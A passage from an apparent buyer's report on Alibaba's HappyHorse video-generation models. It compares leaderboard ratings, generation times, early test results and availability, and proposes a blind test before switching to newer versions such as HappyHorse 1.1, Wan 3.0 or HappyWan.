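HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points in text-to-video without sound, but in June the two were tied at 1211 in text-to-video with sound, 112 points ahead of Kling 3.0 Omni in third place. Each category has its own scale, so the difference between HappyHorse's scores of 1357 without sound and 1211 with sound does not measure how much sound hurt its performance.

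This matters more to most customers than the silent score, because every HappyHorse clip comes with sound. A shop that replaces the soundtrack with licensed music can still use the silent ranking.

In image-to-video with sound, newer models soon overtook it:

| Date in 2026 | HappyHorse-1.0 | HappyHorse 1.1 | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 7th, 1085 | 5th, 1106 | 1192 |
| 26 October | 12th, 1042 | 10th, 1061 | 1140 |

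The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. HappyHorse's score fell from 1085 to 1042, but Artificial Analysis had changed the model it fixes at 1000, so the fall does not mean that the clips got worse. The gap to the leader narrowed from 107 points to 98. HappyHorse dropped five places mainly because several strong models arrived in between. With that gap, it should still win about 36% of comparisons with the leader.

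HappyHorse-1.0 fell more steeply in silent image-to-video. By August it was outside the top five, and the fifth-place model was rated 1325, well below the 1392 in fal's release. Early votes may have inflated its rating, or Artificial Analysis may have recalculated the scale. The anonymous entry in April may also have differed from the model that Alibaba later sold.

Arena.ai, a separate site, ranked Seedance ahead from early on. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives preliminary text-to-video ratings of 1460 for Seedance and 1444 for HappyHorse. On 12 May, Arena (2026) rated ByteDance's top entry at 1457 and Alibaba Token Hub's at 1435, with Google's best model 63 points further back. By mid-November, the Alibaba model highlighted in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) was Wan 3.0, in eighth place.

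The two arenas together suggest that HappyHorse and Seedance were close in the spring and clearly ahead of the rest. The claim that HappyHorse was the best video model in the world relied on comparisons without sound.

### The 38-second claim

The developers report that HappyHorse-1.0 takes about 38 seconds to generate a 1080p clip on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. fal repeats this unverified figure without giving the clip's length. The developers also report a time of about two seconds for a five-second clip at 256p, a resolution that HappyHorse's API doesn't offer.

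Resellers' customers wait much longer. In June, Segmind displayed a time of about 138 seconds, apparently an average. By November it displayed about 223 seconds, nearly six times the claimed figure, although on the same page it told users to expect a 720P clip in about 95 seconds. Runware lists about 2 minutes 34 seconds for a five-second example.

These times don't disprove the claim, because they measure something different. The 38 seconds presumably covers only the chip's work on one clip. A customer's wait also includes:

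- time in the provider's queue and then in Alibaba's
- any safety checks on the prompt and the finished video
- compressing the video and copying it from one company to the next
- the pause before the developer's program next checks whether the job has finished

Alibaba may also use different chips, or run several customers' jobs on one chip at once. Sharing a chip can produce more clips per hour but make each customer wait longer.

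It is also unclear why Segmind's time rose by 62% between June and November. Customers may have ordered longer clips or more of them at 1080P, or Alibaba may have moved machines to newer models. Segmind doesn't break its figure down by length or resolution.

Nobody outside Alibaba can measure the model's speed on an H100, because the weights aren't available. The more useful measurement is what Artificial Analysis calls generation time, which runs from sending the request to finishing the download. Segmind's and Runware's figures don't show how fast fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare is. In its release, fal calls itself one of the fastest ways to use HappyHorse but gives no timings for its service.

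The difference matters most for large batches. A new fal account can run two jobs at once, so 100 clips would take about 32 minutes at 38 seconds each, nearly two hours at Segmind's June time, and more than three hours at its November time. It is safer for a team to plan around the longer figures until it has timed its own jobs.

### What early testers found

The published tests provide more information about the model than about the people using it. Most come from companies that sell HappyHorse or compete with it, and none of those described here follows a customer from first request to finished product.

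The most informative set comes from the reseller OpenRouter, which gave twelve demanding prompts to as many as 28 video models and ranked the results:

| What the prompt asked for | HappyHorse-1.0's rank, all ties |
|---|---|
| A ball bouncing down an upward escalator | 1st of 28 |
| A man and his matching reflection in a mirror | 1st of 28 |
| Steam rising from a mug while everything else holds still | 1st of 27 |
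| A person from a reference image walking out of the frame | 1st of 26 |
| One full orbit around a statue | 2nd of 28 |
| An orange knocking over a glass of water | 3rd of 28 |
| A crowd standing perfectly still while flags move | 4th of 28 |
| A long shop sign that stays readable | 4th of 28 |
| Eight dominoes falling in a row | 7th of 28 |
| A woman passing behind a pillar | 15th of 28 |
| Five candles going out from left to right | 17th of 28 |
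| A traffic light changing from red to green to amber | 22nd of 28 |

HappyHorse did well when one thing moved and the rest of the scene had to stay the same. That is encouraging for the shop with the coffee mug, because its prompt is very close to the steaming-mug test. HappyHorse did badly when several events had to happen in a set order, which is a problem for tutorials and product demonstrations.

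A high rank doesn't prove that the clip was right, and a tie for first could mean that half the models passed. fal found that HappyHorse garbled longer signs, but it could still have ranked fourth if most of its rivals garbled them more. OpenRouter doesn't list the number of attempts with the results.

fal published a smaller comparison of HappyHorse 1.0 and 1.1. Ozuysal, in *Happy Horse 1.1 vs. Happy Horse 1.0*, gave both versions the same five prompts for eight-second clips at 1080p. The scenes were a night-time chase, a choreographed fight, a couple kissing on a railway platform, a coastal drive and a skincare advertisement with a spoken line.

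The notes are mostly praise, but there were two failures. Version 1.1's runner started running backwards at the end of the chase, and the writing on the skincare bottle was unrecognizable. Ozuysal advises supplying a picture of the product through reference-to-video instead. The article shows one clip per prompt from each version and doesn't say how many attempts that took.

In *HappyHorse 1.0 vs Seedance 2.0*, PixVerse, which makes a rival model, tested three prompts with sound. It preferred HappyHorse and found that HappyHorse's lead grew when the sound was on. Companies rarely praise competitors, but three prompts are weaker evidence than the thousands of votes on Artificial Analysis that put the two models level.

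inference.sh, a reseller, is more willing to describe a weakness. It finds HappyHorse's movement more physically convincing than that of Wan 2.7, an older Alibaba model, but says HappyHorse's mistakes can be more jarring.

*RoboJudge* (2026), a research paper, used an AI judge to score videos of robot scenes from 17 models. HappyHorse came first overall with 4.067, ahead of Wan2.6 Flash with 3.927. It owed its lead to following instructions, where it scored 4.313. It came third on obeying physics, with 3.821. The results table lists the model only as "HappyHorse", so the version tested may be 1.0 or 1.1. A good score on robot arms is also weak evidence of how well the model handles human faces or speech.

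### How reliable and widely used it was

OpenRouter also has a rare reliability figure for HappyHorse-1.0. In November, the model's availability there was only 61.68% over three days, with errors and empty responses counted against it. OpenRouter sent every request to Alibaba, so there was no second supplier to fall back on.

Availability over the last 24 hours was 71.42%. Five successes in seven attempts would give that figure, so the number of requests may have been tiny. Even so, a developer should build in retries and not promise customers a clip by an exact time.

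Usage figures are just as scarce. Developers had run HappyHorse-1.0 about 4,600 times by late May on Replicate, a platform for running AI models. Version 1.1 had reached about 15,700 runs by early September, according to Replicate's *alibaba/happyhorse-1.1*. A run is one request, so a single developer testing prompts could account for hundreds of runs.

Neither HappyHorse version is in the top ten of OpenRouter's *Video Model Rankings*, which count weekly requests. Wan 3.0 is second with 54,000 and the ninth-placed model had 15,000, so HappyHorse must have had fewer. OpenRouter lists five apps for HappyHorse-1.0, including "LLM PlayGround video tests" and "Solsice Landing Teaser". All five are marked new and show no recorded usage, so they look more like experiments than established products.

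No comparable figures are available for fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare, so it is impossible to say how many developers took up the model at launch or how many kept using it after their first few clips.

### A test a buyer can run

A buyer can find any large difference between two models with 60 clips. Comparing HappyHorse 1.0 with 1.1 this way would cost about $42 in total on fal, using five-second clips at 720P.

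1. **Choose ten prompts from real work.** Most should be ordinary jobs, such as animating product photographs. Include at least one sequence in a fixed order and one spoken sentence with exact wording, if the business needs them.
2. **Decide what counts as usable before generating anything.** For the mug, the logo must be readable in the last frame, the handle must stay on the same side and no extra objects may appear.
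3. **Generate each prompt three times on each model.** Keep the length, resolution and shape the same, but change the seed each time. Alternate between the models so that a busy hour affects both.
4. **Record every job.** Note when the program sent the request, when the download finished, any error and the charge. Include failed jobs.
5. **Hide which model made each clip.** Somebody who won't be judging should give the files random names. Turn off watermarks, which could give the answer away.
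6. **Judge twice.** First mark each clip as usable or not, then compare the clips in pairs and choose the better one.

The two judgments can differ. *StreamEval* (2026), a test of 38 interactive video-generation models, found that models that made good-looking video did not always follow requests reliably. A clip that looks excellent but shows the wrong mug should win its comparison and still be counted as unusable.

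Human judges are also poorly suited to some checks. NVIDIA, which offers software for running blind comparisons, recommends them for subjective questions and direct measurement where there is a correct answer. A program can check a clip's length and resolution, and checking the spelling of a brand name doesn't require a vote.

Suppose 12 of the 30 clips from version 1.0 are usable and the typical wait is 140 seconds. The shop needs an average of 2.5 attempts per usable clip, so each one costs $1.75 and takes nearly six minutes if the attempts run one after another. The slowest jobs also matter, especially if a customer is waiting on a web page.

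Small differences in a test of this size mean very little. If 12 of 30 clips are usable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. If the other model produced 15 usable clips, the shop should treat the result as a draw and choose on price or speed. If it produced 24, the difference is almost certainly real.

The same caution applies to the paired comparisons. A model that truly wins 59% of the time, as HappyHorse did against Seedance at launch, would typically win about 18 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 18% of the time, but is much less likely to produce 21 or more wins.

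### Staying on 1.0 or moving

HappyHorse 1.1 is a modest improvement over 1.0. Cloudflare says its movement is livelier, its picture quality is better and it follows instructions more closely. In October it was 19 points ahead of 1.0 on Artificial Analysis, which means winning about 53% of comparisons between the two. Ozuysal also saw no big jump in quality but noticed better character movement, despite the runner who turned around.

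On fal, version 1.1 adds four aspect ratios (21:9, 9:21, 5:4 and 4:5) to the original five. It costs less at 1080P and keeps the same clip lengths and prompt limits. Developers should be able to reuse an existing text-to-video request by changing only the endpoint.

fal offers version 1.1 for text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video, but not for video editing. Developers whose products edit customers' clips have to keep using 1.0 for that job or find another model.

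Developers may not be able to use HappyHorse-1.0 indefinitely. Runware has marked the model as deprecated, meaning it plans to switch it off, and directs customers to Wan 3.0. Other providers may keep it longer, but a developer who depends on 1.0 should already have a tested replacement.

Based on arena results, Wan 3.0 is a stronger candidate than 1.1. In October it ranked fifth in image-to-video with sound, 85 points above HappyHorse-1.0, so it should win about 62% of comparisons between them. OpenRouter lists a maximum clip length of 30 seconds for Wan 3.0, twice HappyHorse's limit.

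HappyWan, which Alibaba released on 8 December, makes 45-second clips and accepts up to 70 reference inputs, compared with nine images for HappyHorse-1.0. According to 快科技, the larger number of references should help commercial videos keep people, clothes, settings and products consistent. HappyWan also supports dozens of languages and dialects, whereas fal claimed seven for HappyHorse-1.0's lip-sync.

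The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tried two 45-second clips on release day, described in *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026). The first is a fight in a teahouse. A swordsman knocks a teacup into the air at the start, and his opponent catches it at the end, after more than twenty seconds of fighting. In the second, a dancer moves through five settings while her face and clothes stay the same.

Both results are impressive, because HappyHorse-1.0 could not have made either clip in a single run. But the reviewer deliberately picked difficult scenes and describes successes without saying how many attempts they took. Longer clips quickly become harder to get right. If each five-second stretch has a 70% chance of being good, as in the earlier cost example, only 4% of 45-second clips would be good throughout. For half of the clips to be good throughout, each stretch would need a 93% chance of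 being good.

HappyWan's editing tools may therefore matter as much as its clip length. Users can change a chosen time segment or part of the picture without regenerating the whole video. If each stretch has a 70% chance of being good, a 45-second clip would have two or three bad stretches on average, and repairing those could be far cheaper than starting again. This only works if the repaired segments match the rest of the video, which buyers should test.

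Developers can call HappyWan through Alibaba's Qwen AI platform. *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (第一财经, 2026) also lists other places to use it, including the Qwen app and the video services LibTV and Flova, but not fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare. A team using one of those three can move to HappyHorse 1.1 now with little work, and can try HappyWan separately if it needs longer scenes or many references.
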